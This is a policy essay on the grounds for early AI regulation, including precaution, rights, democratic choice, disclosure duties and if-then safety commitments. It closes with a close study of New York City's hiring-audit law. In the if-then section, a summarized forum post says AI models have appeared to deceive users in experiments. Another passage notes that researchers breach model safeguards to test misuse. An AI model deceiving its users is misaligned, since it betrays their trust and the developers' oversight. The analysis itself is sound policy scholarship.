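*Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) argues that regulators who don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is should pay for the option of preventing it later. The International Center for Law & Economics uses the same option value to argue for holding off on rules. The argument favours whichever choice is easier to undo. A legislature can repeal a testing requirement, with some political difficulty, but a developer who publishes an open-weight model cannot get the copies back. *Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2010) warns that any loss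 is irreversible in a sense, because time runs one way, and this includes the loss of a start-up that was never founded. The term is useful only if it refers to unusually large or unique losses.

The usual argument for putting the burden of proof on the developer, which Sunstein credits to the scholar Jonathan Wiener, is that whoever proposes an activity is best placed to produce information about it. How demanding this is depends on what the developer has to show. No one can currently show with near-certainty that a general-purpose model is safe, so requiring that amounts to a ban. Requiring a developer to run specified tests and explain the results is a modest process rule.

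In a debate hosted by Liron Shapira on whether to ban superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, Max Tegmark argued for a regulator like the Food and Drug Administration, the US agency that approves medicines. Dean Ball doubted that any leading company would release a model that seemed able to overthrow the government. Ball is probably right about companies that know their model has this ability, but a company that hasn't discovered it is a harder case.

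The American Enterprise Institute's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) argues that precautionary frameworks suit older AI systems but fit language models badly, and favors rules for specific applications. Such rules work for a hiring tool or a medical chatbot, but they work less well for preventing AI from helping with biological weapons, because no one will register that use as an application.

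Vredenburgh raises a problem that affects even the narrow versions of the precautionary principle. Precaution permits each new model, because it adds very little risk and offers real benefits, but forbids the whole series, because all the models together may add a lot of risk. The principle gives regulators no basis for deciding whether to judge each model or the series. Taleb and colleagues judge the series, since they treat every small risk of ruin as one of many, but politicians usually face one decision at a time. Vredenburgh expects them to judge each decision on its own, as they have with climate change.

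### Rights

Suppose a landlord steams open a tenant's letters, reads them and reseals them perfectly. The tenant never finds out and loses nothing. Most people would still say that the landlord has wronged the tenant, and that lawmakers don't need to know how many landlords do this before banning it.

The rights argument for early AI rules is that some practices wrong a person whether or not an injury follows. If so, neither the error rate nor the number of injuries can show that such a practice is acceptable. Preventing these wrongs is an ordinary purpose of law, so a legislature may act without statistics. To tell whether someone is making this argument, one can ask whether they would still object to a system that made no errors. Someone who would accept facial recognition once it stopped misidentifying people is worried about harm, but a person making the rights argument might object even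 more to a flawless version.

The European Union's AI Act bans a short list of practices largely on principle. They include subliminal manipulation, "social scoring" of people by their behaviour or characteristics, and predicting crime from profiling. *Recital 28*, published by the European Commission, says these practices "contradict Union values" such as human dignity and equality, and conflict with fundamental rights such as privacy. It does not estimate how many people they have hurt. *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, similarly says they "inherently violate" rights. The Act's label for them, "unacceptable risk", is a little misleading because it suggests that lawmakers measured the risk.

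The newest prohibition is a clear example of acting before harm is measured. On December 2, 2026, the EU began to apply a ban on "nudification" (European Commission, 2026, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*). According to the text in Jarovsky (2026), *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, it covers systems that generate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A company that sells such a system breaks the law even if nobody can show that a victim lost a job or suffered distress. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Legislators added the ban in the same package that postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

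At least one item on the list works differently. According to a summary by EPR, a European network of disability services, the ban on exploiting people's age, disability or poverty covers systems that distort people's behaviour and so cause harm. This makes it closer to an ordinary safety rule.

One objection is that anyone can say a technology they dislike violates dignity. Dignity has no unit of measurement, so no finding could show that a system respects it. People might have said the same about photographs or telephone directories, and future researchers might find today's objections to AI just as quaint.

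Courts and legislatures weigh a claim of rights against the stated aim of the practice. European courts typically ask whether the aim is legitimate, whether the practice serves it, whether something less intrusive would do, and whether the gain justifies the intrusion. The AI Act reflects this kind of weighing. According to INNOQ's *Prohibited AI Practices*, its ban on live facial recognition by police in public places has exceptions for investigating listed serious crimes that carry at least four years in prison.

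This answers the objection, but the weighing requires evidence again. Whether live facial recognition helps the police find suspects, and whether ordinary detective work would do as well, are empirical questions. But the rights view requires the police to show that the intrusion achieves something, whereas the waiting view requires critics to show that the system injures people. The argument is weakest for bans without exceptions, where lawmakers have done the weighing once for every future case. Rights can also conflict, as when a ban on fabricated images also covers political satire.

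The EU's list of banned AI practices has little enforcement history to judge it by. It took effect in February 2025, and about a year later the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any enforcement.

Some people expect that only a serious accident will win support for strong AI rules. Vredenburgh makes a rights-based argument that a regulator who kept rules loose in the hope of such an accident would be using the victims as a mere means to protect everyone else. The argument does not apply to a regulator who keeps rules loose to help the economy, without intending harm.

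### Democratic choice

A legislature can make shops close on a public holiday, or let people cancel a doorstep sale within a few days, without a study of how many workers or buyers would otherwise suffer. It is normally enough that voters want the rule and that it can be repealed. People who defend early AI rules on this ground argue that those who live or work under a practice are entitled to a say in its terms. Democracies already set terms for employers and sellers by vote, they say, so a vote is enough for AI too unless AI is different in some relevant way.

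In a passage Tokson quotes, Narayanan and Kapoor write that the state should not limit freedom "based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". Tokson answers that this standard would invalidate a great many existing laws and block most new ones. He is right about the standard as they word it. Narayanan and Kapoor could defend a narrower standard that covers only restrictions on research or speech, where majorities have often been wrong, but a rule requiring employers to tell staff that software is scoring them would probably pass it.

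Sunstein worries that the public misjudges risk by focusing on how bad an outcome would be and neglecting how unlikely it is. A review of his work in America Magazine objects that his paternalistic response to public fear undercuts people's rights. Both points can be right. Workers may overestimate the chance that a scheduling program will cost them their jobs and still be entitled to bargain over the program, because the jobs are theirs.

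A harder objection is that organised groups, rather than "the people", usually decide the details, and they can present their own interests as public concern. Sunstein gives the example of European farmers who invoked precaution to keep out American competitors, who were far more likely to grow genetically modified crops. Similarly, an established profession can call for human review of AI output either because it makes customers safer or because its members do the reviewing. The customers who would pay less without that requirement are numerous and scattered, and few of them will attend a hearing.

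Requiring statistics before acting favours whoever holds the data. A warehouse operator knows how fast its software makes people work and how many of them get hurt. If legislators will act only on measured harm, the operator can defeat a bill by withholding its records. Groups that can afford research have the same advantage, as the tobacco industry did.

This reply shows that both standards can be captured, but it doesn't show that a vote is fair. How much weight a vote deserves depends mainly on who cast it and whether they can change their minds. The case for a rule about software that directs warehouse workers is strong if those workers supported it, even without data, but the case for a rule is weak if its costs fall mostly on people who had no say in it. Since a vote provides no evidence that a rule works, it is a better justification for rules that legislators can easily repeal.

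### Which grounds actual laws rely on

Most AI laws mix these grounds, but each usually rests mainly on one. San Francisco's ban on facial recognition rested mainly on rights, since there were no local injuries to count. Laws against sexual deepfakes also rest on rights, because the wrong is the lack of consent. Supporters of worker protections have relied mostly on democratic choice, arguing that people who work under a system should help set its terms. Laws on companion chatbots are mainly precautionary, and followed reports of suicides by young users. Senate Bill 1047 and the later laws on frontier models are precautionary too, but the catastrophes they address have not happened. New York City's hiring law starts from job applicants' right not to face discrimination, but it requires employers to have bias measured and does not forbid any particular result, so none of the three grounds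 explains it well.

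## The case for rules that produce evidence

Legislators who wait for evidence rely on others to produce it. Casper and colleagues want them to pass laws that help produce it. Their proposal builds on the distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with an AI system, and process rules, which limit how developers work.

Casper and colleagues think that not knowing whether a use of AI is harmful is a reason to pass a law requiring tests, because testing is how people would find out. The same lack of evidence may justify delaying a ban.

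A duty to test also becomes a limit if the law forbids release until the results satisfy someone. Casper and colleagues mostly avoid this because their proposals require documents and reports rather than particular results. A developer with poor security could comply by accurately reporting that its security is poor.

### Fifteen goals

"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" lists 15 goals for regulators. Four of these would help a government learn who is building what: a public institute to study AI risks, a register of frontier models (including those never released), basic facts about each model, and records of the computing power used for it. Another five concern risks and safeguards: the developer's own risk assessment, an independent one, a plan for reducing the risks, and descriptions of security measures and of any procedure for shutting the model down.

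Three goals cover models already in use, through monitoring reports, incident reports and labels on AI-generated content. The other three are meant to get the information to people who can act on it. Developers would publish redacted documents and give regulators the full versions, courts could compare a defendant's documents with its rivals', and whistleblowers would get protection.

Casper and colleagues scored seven jurisdictions against the list in February 2025. These are the totals:

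| Jurisdiction | Fully met | Partly met | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 7 (one only proposed) | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Brazil | 3 (all only proposed) | 3 (all only proposed) | 9 |
| United States | 1 | 2 (both only proposed) | 12 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 14 |

Some of the scores are out of date because later laws on frontier models adopted many of these duties, including the safety frameworks and incident reports that CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes. The scores also measure which rules are written down, not how they work in practice. For example, the EU gets full marks for incident reporting, but OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident to European regulators.

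### Why compulsory documents might change behaviour

Casper and colleagues expect the documents to make companies more careful as well as better understood. They call this the "7D effect", short for "Duty to Due Diligence from Discoverable Documentation of Dangerous Deeds". A document is discoverable if an opponent in a lawsuit can demand to see it.

Without a legal duty to assess risks, a company is safest writing nothing down. Casper and colleagues cite *Grimshaw v. Ford*, a 1981 appeal over the fuel tank of the Ford Pinto, as an example of a company losing a case after discussing risks internally. If the law requires a risk assessment, writing nothing becomes a breach, and a judge may later compare the company's assessment with a competitor's. A thin assessment would look bad, and the easiest way to write a convincing one is to assess the risks properly.

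This argument relies on incentives, and it works only if someone with power over the company reads the documents. Under California's 2025 frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53, developers report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains that public records laws do not cover these reports, and that the office publishes only anonymized yearly summaries. The state has reasons for this, including protecting trade secrets and cybersecurity, but someone injured by a model may never learn that a report exists.

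Companies can also satisfy a documentation duty with text their lawyers have stripped of useful information. Letting courts compare competitors' documents is meant to prevent this, but it would fail if the whole industry wrote equally uninformative documents. None of the seven jurisdictions had adopted that measure.

### What the duties cost

Casper and colleagues call the costs "practically negligible" for only one kind of rule, which requires developers to register a system once its cost or computing power passes a threshold. The worst outcome they foresee from it is that some companies do more paperwork than regulators intended. For their full list of rules, they claim only that the burden is generally far lighter than that of substantive rules, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already promised to do the most demanding things on the list.

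The largest developers can comply with California's transparency-report requirement at almost no cost. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the state treats a developer as compliant if it already publishes the same information in the "system cards" that accompany new models. The public learns almost nothing new from these developers, but they can no longer quietly stop publishing. Most of the new information would come from developers that do not already publish, and they would bear most of the cost.

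Ordinary businesses are a harder case. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* examines California's official cost estimate for rules on automated decisions. The state assumed that programmers would need 240 to 360 hours at $91.14 an hour, or $21,874 to $32,810 per business in the first year. The upper figure is about 0.03% of the cost of training a $100 million model. If 10,000 ordinary businesses had to do the same work, they would together spend $219 million to $328 million.

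*The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* (Rinehart, 2025) estimates a much higher cost for Assembly Bill 1018, at $2 million to $6 million per firm over ten years. The bill would cover automated systems that make important decisions about people. Rinehart got these numbers by asking four large language models, which is weak evidence. His objection to the bill's scope is stronger, because California's State Water Board had warned that even Excel workbooks might fall under it.

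The burden of a rule depends heavily on how many firms it covers and how small they are. Casper and colleagues exempt small firms with thresholds for cost and computing power, which they admit are poor proxies for risk. Poor proxies are tolerable for catastrophic risks from frontier models, because a badly placed threshold for a process rule mostly causes unnecessary paperwork. These thresholds don't help with discrimination in hiring, where thousands of ordinary employers hold the records and few of them train large models.

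Companies also worry that disclosure is the first step towards bans. Casper and colleagues accept that regulation and liability can expand over time, but argue that information leads to limits only if it persuades people to adopt them. They add that a democratic society should not need protection from facts about what it consumes. This is a good answer to anyone who fears what accurate information would show.

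This answer is weaker if the information misleads. If a law makes developers report incidents but not total use, legislators can't calculate how often incidents occur, and a rare problem can look common. The 15 goals include monitoring reports, which could supply the total, but in February 2025 only the EU fully or partly required them. A country that adopts the goals piecemeal could easily get incident counts before usage figures. The answer also leaves out the courts, where a jury can find a developer liable based on a disclosed document without any legislature voting on the matter.

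### How near the two camps have come

Casper and colleagues sharply criticized the 2024 paper in which Bommasani and colleagues called for a high standard of evidence. They thought its milestones were easy to agree with but "unworkably vague". One milestone was a taxonomy of AI risks, although other researchers had already published such a taxonomy.

In July 2025 Bommasani and 19 colleagues set out a more concrete plan in the journal *Science*. In Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), an interview published by a Stanford institute, Bommasani explained that policy should speed up the production of evidence so that governments are not "paralyzed" without it. The plan has six parts:

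1. Governments should encourage testing before release, including by outsiders. The testers should disclose who paid them, how much time and access they had, and whether they were free to publish bad results.
2. Major companies should have to disclose more about their safety practices, to the public as well as to governments, because journalists and academics are often the ones who find harms.
3. Governments should monitor harms after release. Developers say less about how people use their models than about almost anything else, and there is no agreed standard for what counts as an incident or who must report it.
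4. The law should protect good-faith outside researchers. To measure how easily people can misuse a model, a researcher often has to break through its safeguards, which violates most companies' terms of service and risks a ban or a lawsuit.
5. Governments should strengthen defences that already have good evidence behind them, such as checks on suppliers of biological materials and better software security.
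6. Governments should help experts reach a consensus, or at least establish where they disagree.

Nearly all of this is compatible with the 15 goals. The *Science* paper also acknowledges that industries have used demands for evidence to justify inaction. It lists its signatories' business ties, which Casper and colleagues had criticised the earlier paper for omitting. One signatory is Narayanan, who opposes using extinction estimates to justify restricting AI.

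They still disagree about what should be mandatory. Casper and colleagues would require independent risk assessments, whereas Bommasani and colleagues would "incentivize" testing before release and require only disclosure. Casper and colleagues defend thresholds based on computing power for process rules, while Bommasani and colleagues warn against relying on them absolutely. Casper and colleagues also want the documents to create legal exposure, which the *Science* plan does not include. Casado does not share this partial agreement, because his objection to departing from existing regulation also covers a new disclosure law.

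Neither group says what finding would justify a substantive rule. Without that standard, a government could collect evidence for years and still have the same argument about whether it is sufficient.

### If-then commitments and who judges the "if"

One way to settle that argument in advance is an if-then commitment, a promise or rule that a stated finding will trigger a stated response. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, gives an example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The "if" is a model whose advice would give a malicious person with no special expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months, a substantial chance, say more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The "then" is that the developer may release the model only where determined users reliably fail to get such advice, and may store it only where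 terrorists are very unlikely to steal it.

Like the blueprint that Bommasani and colleagues proposed in 2024, an if-then commitment is something that people who disagree about the risk can all sign, because it requires little of sceptics beyond testing. The newsletter Transformer argued in 2024 that if-then commitments are a form of evidence-based policy, since no restriction begins until the evidence arrives. Many companies have adopted the idea, and Bengio and colleagues describe it as a key part of developers' safety frameworks. Amazon's framework, for example, rules out public release of a model that reaches a threshold until suitable safeguards are in place.

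It is difficult to test whether the "if" condition has been met. The ideal experiment would give ordinary people a model and ask them to build a weapon, which is out of the question. Researchers can ask volunteers to do similar laboratory work with a harmless substitute, but this is slow and expensive, so they usually ask the model questions about biology or chemistry. A model that does badly probably cannot advise a weapon-maker, but one that does well might not be able to either. Karnofsky suggests acting when a model is close to the threshold but has not yet reached it, and accepts that nobody will ever be able to rule out a dangerous capability completely.

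Somebody also has to decide whether the condition is met, and so far the company has usually done so. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that one way to meet it is for the company to "observe or expect" as much progress in one year as it would otherwise make in two, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. In August 2026 Anthropic reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two.

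METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw the unredacted figures. It agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private figures, but that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards "not yet". In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) read a second METR report as showing that the company had already crossed the threshold. Four days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

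Although the threshold included a number, well-informed people disagreed about whether Anthropic had reached it. Outsiders could not settle the matter because Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster, which may well be true. It had also written the threshold and later updated it, according to its *Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic eventually concluded that it had crossed the threshold, so a company judging itself is not always lenient. But the public could not check its earlier conclusion that it had not crossed it.

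Outside review helps only up to a point. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its finding of very low risk, but METR cannot overrule the company.

Companies can also change the commitment. *Silent Revision* (2026) compares every public version of twelve developers' safety frameworks with the developers' own accounts of what changed. It counts the material changes missing from those accounts, and concludes that outsiders have trouble seeing revisions and that the omissions are not random. California now requires large developers to publish a modified framework, with a justification, within 30 days of a material change. That makes a change easier to spot, though the company still chooses the new wording.

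*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines conditions that people might have written in 2020, such as pausing development if an AI system appeared to deceive its users. AI models have since met or nearly met these conditions, and development did not pause. This could mean that people abandon their thresholds when they reach them, or that the 2020 conditions would have been badly drafted, since a model can behave deceptively in an experiment without being dangerous. Either way, people may give little weight to a condition set years in advance once it is met.

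Transformer describes three ways to set commitments for AI companies. Companies can make voluntary promises, governments can require companies to write commitments and keep them, or governments can write the commitments themselves. Transformer prefers the second, which Senate Bill 1047 followed, because companies under competitive pressure break voluntary promises and governments do not yet know enough to set the details. But a company that writes its own conditions can write ones it will never meet. Karnofsky expects the system to need qualified outside auditors and eventually regulation.

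He also thinks if-then commitments suit sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents. For biased hiring or unreliable medical answers, there may be no single finding that would trigger a commitment.

### One calculation for three views

A small calculation shows where the three views differ. Suppose legislators are considering a rule that costs 10 in each of two periods. The risk is real with probability *p*. If it is real, the rule prevents 100 of harm per period, and otherwise it prevents nothing.

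People who favour waiting usually assume that the truth will come out without a rule and that a rule, once passed, is permanent. Passing it now gains 100*p* − 10 on average in each period, or 200*p* − 20 in total. Legislators who wait gain nothing in the first period. In the second they pass the rule only if the risk is real, which gains 90 with probability *p*. Acting now is better when:

200*p* − 20 > 90*p*
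110*p* > 20
*p* > 2/11, or about 0.18

Now suppose the truth still comes out either way, but legislators can repeal the rule. If they pass it now, they gain 100*p* − 10 in the first period and keep the rule only if the risk is real, which adds 90*p*. The total is 190*p* − 10, which exceeds 90*p* when *p* is above 0.10.

The threshold is also 0.10 if legislators never learn the truth. Passing the rule now gains 200*p* − 20, and passing it a period late gains half as much, so there is no benefit to waiting if the rule is worth passing.

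The case for an evidence-producing rule is strongest when legislators can learn whether the harm is real only by passing the rule, and can then repeal it. If *p* is the probability that the harm is real, acting now gains 190*p* − 10. Waiting gains nothing if *p* is below 0.10, because legislators will have learned nothing by the second period and should not act then either. So acting now is better when *p* is above 1/19, or about 0.05.

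| Assumption | Pass the rule now if *p* is above |
|---|---|
| Truth comes out without a rule; rule is permanent | 0.18 |
| Truth comes out either way; legislators can repeal the rule | 0.10 |
| Truth never comes out | 0.10 |
| Truth comes out only through the rule; legislators can repeal it | 0.05 |

A pure disclosure rule can be worthwhile at still lower probabilities. Suppose it costs 1, prevents no harm, and shows within one period whether the risk is real. Legislators then pass the expensive rule only if the risk is real, for an average gain of 90*p* − 1. This beats doing nothing when *p* is above 1/90, or about 0.01, and beats passing a permanent limit at once when *p* is below 19/110, or about 0.17. But if the truth would have come out anyway, the disclosure rule costs 1 and adds nothing.

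The argument from precaution assumes a larger harm. If the harm is *H* per period rather than 100, the first threshold in the table becomes 20/(*H* + 10). For an *H* of 10,000 that is about 0.002, so even a slim chance of harm justifies a permanent rule. As *H* grows without limit, the threshold falls to zero, which is the difficulty with treating ruin as infinitely bad. The calculation is less useful to someone who objects to a practice on grounds of rights. A person who believes that scanning a face without consent wrongs its owner is already certain of the harm, so for them *p* is 1.

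For everyone else, the right policy depends on four questions that the history of actual AI laws can help answer:

1. Does waiting produce evidence? If not, the 0.18 threshold does not apply, and the case for delay loses most of its force.
2. Do rules produce evidence? A disclosure law that yields empty documents costs money and teaches legislators nothing.
3. Do striking cases foretell measured harm? Legislators often have little else from which to guess *p*, and they need to know how far a single shocking report should raise it.
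4. Do legislators correct early rules that turn out badly? A legal power of repeal that nobody uses leaves the rule as good as permanent, and the threshold goes back up to 0.18.

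## Whether New York's hiring audits supplied the missing evidence

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 is a clear example of an evidence-seeking rule for AI. An employer that screens job applicants with certain kinds of software must hire an independent auditor every year to calculate how the results differ by sex and by race or ethnicity, and must publish a summary. The law doesn't stop an employer from using a tool that turns out to be biased, so its value depends mostly on what the audits reveal. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, which makes it an early test of the argument that legislators who lack evidence can pass a law to get some.

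### What the council knew

Laurie Cumbo, the city council's majority leader, sponsored the bill. Supporters and opponents both cited Amazon's software for ranking job applicants, which the company had trained on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. The software learned to mark down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon scrapped it. CBS News' *New York City wants to restrict artificial intelligence in hiring* reported that the company never used the tool, while Insurance Journal's *New York City Aims to Be First to Rein in AI Hiring Tools* (2021) said Amazon had "abandoned its use". Either way, the case shows that hiring software can learn to discriminate, but not how often the software employers use does so.

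The council's technology committee heard other evidence in November 2020, when the computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich strongly supported the bill. In *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich before New York City Council Committee on Technology*, Stoyanovich (2020) described an experiment at Carnegie Mellon University that created two sets of artificial web users, identical except for their stated gender. Google showed an advertisement for coaching towards highly paid executive jobs 1,852 times to the male group and 318 times to the female group. The comparison group makes this good evidence about advertising, but Local Law 144 covers only the screening of people who have already applied for a job or are up for promotion.

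Stoyanovich also cited a report that online personality tests disproportionately rejected people with depression or bipolar disorder. The audits do not cover disability either. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Amendments to Int. No. 1894* (2021), a letter from 20 organisations, gave one reason this is hard to fix. Disabilities vary so much, and people experience the same disability so differently, that a statistical audit can't capture them as well as it captures race or sex.

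Albert Fox Cahn, who runs the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York privacy group, opposed the bill as drafted. In *Statement of Albert Fox Cahn, Esq* (2020), he relied on the Amazon tool and on a healthcare algorithm that had reduced the number of Black patients identified for extra care by more than half.

So the council had reason to think that hiring software could discriminate, but it had almost no evidence on how many New York employers used such software, how often it discriminated, or whether human recruiters were any better. Stoyanovich acknowledged that nobody had comprehensively surveyed the tools. A year later she said of the law in Fortune (2021), "At least in New York City, it will give us that information."

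### Vendors for, civil rights groups against

Companies that sell hiring software backed the bill. Athena Karp, chief executive of HiredScore, and Frida Polli, founder of Pymetrics, spoke in favor of it at the hearing. HireVue, which runs video interviews, welcomed it. The Greater New York Chamber of Commerce told Fortune that employers were unlikely to find it a burden.

Many groups that represent job applicants opposed the draft. In a letter published as Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *Int. 1894-2020* (2020), twelve organisations, including the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund and the New York Civil Liberties Union, told Cumbo they could not support it. Cahn called it "a rubber stamp for some of the worst forms of algorithmic discrimination". He objected mainly that a company could find bias in its product, publish the audit and keep selling the product. In April 2021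 thirteen labour and civil society groups asked for a complete moratorium on the tools until the city had a workable way to regulate them, in Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *Letter to Council Member Cumbo on Amending Intro 1894-2020*.

The bill's contents explain this unusual line-up. A vendor with good results would gain from a law that made its rivals publish theirs, and a vendor with bad results would face no penalty for them. The civil rights and labour groups wanted a substantive rule, but the bill offered a process rule. Manish Raghavan, a Cornell researcher with no product to sell, took a position in between. In *Testimony of Manish Raghavan before New York City Council Committee on Technology* (2020), he called the bill a step in the right direction but warned that no audit can certify a tool as free of bias.

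According to Maurer (2020), in *New York City Considers Regulating AI Hiring Tools*, the 2020 draft of the bill made vendors responsible for auditing a tool before they sold it. The version the council passed made employers responsible and required the auditor to be independent, as the twelve organisations had asked. But the council turned down their requests to make employers send audit results to the city's human rights commission, to give rejected applicants a new right to sue, and to penalise the use of a biased tool.

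The council passed the bill 38 to 4 on November 10, 2021, according to Brookings' *Why New York City is cracking down on AI in hiring*. Mayor Bill de Blasio let it become law without signing it.

### How the rules narrowed the law

New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) covers software whose output "substantially" assists or replaces an employer's own judgement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection then had to decide what that meant. Under its final rules, software counts only if the employer does at least one of these things:

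- relies on the software's output alone;
- gives the output more weight than any other single factor;
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, such as a manager's decision.

Suppose two employers buy the same program for scoring résumés, and both give work experience 25% of the weight. The first gives the score 40% and an interview 35%, so it needs an audit. The second gives the score 35% and the interview 40%, so it doesn't. The program scores applicants the same way at both firms. An outsider can't see the weights, and many firms have probably never written any down.

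The department heard objections to this definition before adopting it. At a January 2023 hearing, transcribed in the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP Rules Hearing* (2023), Shea Brown, the head of the auditing firm BABL AI, said employers very rarely used software in the way the draft described. Polli said in a statement that many, if not most, hiring technologies would be exempt. Both had commercial reasons to want a broader law, since BABL AI sells audits and Pymetrics competes with the older tools that would not need audits. But council member Selvena Brooks-Powers, who had voted for the law, also warned of a loophole. Andrew Hamilton, a former president of the New York chapter of the National Black MBA Association, thought the definition would ensure "zero impact".

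For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) read the 46 written comments on the final round of rules and interviewed 16 auditors and other experts. The department kept the "substantially assist" test, as industry commenters had asked, though civil society groups had frequently asked it to delete the test. Interviewees who knew how the law was drafted said that software vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition. The department postponed the law twice while writing the rules and began enforcing it in July 2023.

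### How a bias audit works

An audit under the law goes roughly like this:

1. The employer decides that its software is covered.
2. It hires an auditor with no financial stake in the result.
3. The auditor obtains records of applicants whom the software has assessed. These can come from several employers that use the same product. If there are too few records for a statistically meaningful audit, the auditor can use "test data", meaning anything other than records of real use.
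4. The auditor sorts the applicants by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, and counts those whose sex or race is unknown.
5. For software that selects people, the auditor calculates the share of each group that it selected. For software that gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median.
6. The auditor calculates each group's impact ratio from these rates, and may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data.
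7. The employer posts a summary on its website and tells applicants at least ten business days in advance that it will use the software.

Applicants may ask for a different selection process, but the employer usually doesn't have to provide one. Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for later ones, and each day counts as a separate violation.

*Auditing the Audits*, by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, gives an example of how to calculate an impact ratio. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the software selects 50 men and 40 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. The impact ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8, which just satisfies the four-fifths rule. Selecting one fewer woman would lower it to 0.78.

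With so few applicants, neither number means much. Even if the software treated men and women alike, chance would produce a gap of ten percentage points or more, in either direction, about 18% of the time. With 10,000 men and 10,000 women, a gap that large would almost certainly be real. Readers therefore need the number of applicants as well as the ratio.

The median causes a different problem for software that scores applicants. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median. The published ratio is 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 15 of them are men, the ratio of women's interview rate to men's is 0.05 ÷ 0.15, or 0.33. Gerchick and colleagues point out that employers set their own cut-offs, which the audits don't account for.

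An impact ratio also doesn't measure how well the software finds suitable people. A program that picked applicants at random would do very well in an audit with enough data. Stoyanovich told the department that her team had tested two personality-assessment products, and that one of them often gave a different profile when the same résumé arrived as a PDF instead of plain text. Raghavan had asked the council to make auditors check whether a tool is better at identifying strong candidates in one group than in another, a problem called "differential validity", but the law doesn't require this check. Software with this problem can select Black and white applicants at equal rates and still pass over the best Black applicants far more often than the best white ones.

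### Counting the employers that complied

Wright and colleagues tested whether an ordinary job-seeker could find the audits. In October and November 2023 they had 155 Cornell students search the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the software. Only 11 employers had published both.

Wright and colleagues don't conclude from these numbers that almost every employer was breaking the law, because an employer may have no audit on its website for several reasons. It may not use hiring software, or may have decided that the rules don't cover the software it uses. It may never have heard of the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have paid for an audit and decided not to publish it. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Researchers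 can count the employers that have complied but not the employers that had to, so they can't calculate a compliance rate.

The team emailed employers to check its results, and 26 replied. Of these, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One of the others said it used such software elsewhere but had stopped using it for New York jobs to comply. That may have protected some applicants, but it also ended the software's use in the only place where anyone would have audited it.

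The sample came from employers that had recruited Cornell graduates or ranked among the top providers of internships, so it is weak evidence about shops, warehouses or restaurants. A larger search had a similar result. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. More than 98% of those companies use software to manage job applications, according to an industry report. The rules wouldn't cover much of that software, but it is still hard to believe that only 2% had a covered tool.

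### What the audits said

Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits in 44 reports from 31 organisations. In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had earlier found that only 9 of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8.

The two results don't necessarily conflict. Wright and colleagues counted ratios, while Gerchick and colleagues counted audits that contained at least one low ratio. If an audit reports 20 ratios for various combinations of sex and race, and each independently has a 4% chance of falling below 0.8, the audit has a 56% chance of containing at least one low ratio. The larger collection also included a second year of audits, so the tools may have differed.

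All the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found involved race, or race and sex together, and none came from comparing men with women overall. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, software had selected or scored a non-white group at less than four-fifths of the white rate. The other 59% showed no clear pattern. Small groups produce erratic ratios, so some of the 53% is probably noise, but readers can rarely tell from the audits how much.

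Data quality varied widely. Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants. Some of the others used test data with no apparent connection to how the software behaves in practice. In one, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. In another, every group had exactly the same selection rate. Several employers that used HireVue also appeared to have posted results from the same analyses, so a reader couldn't tell which employer's applicants the results covered.

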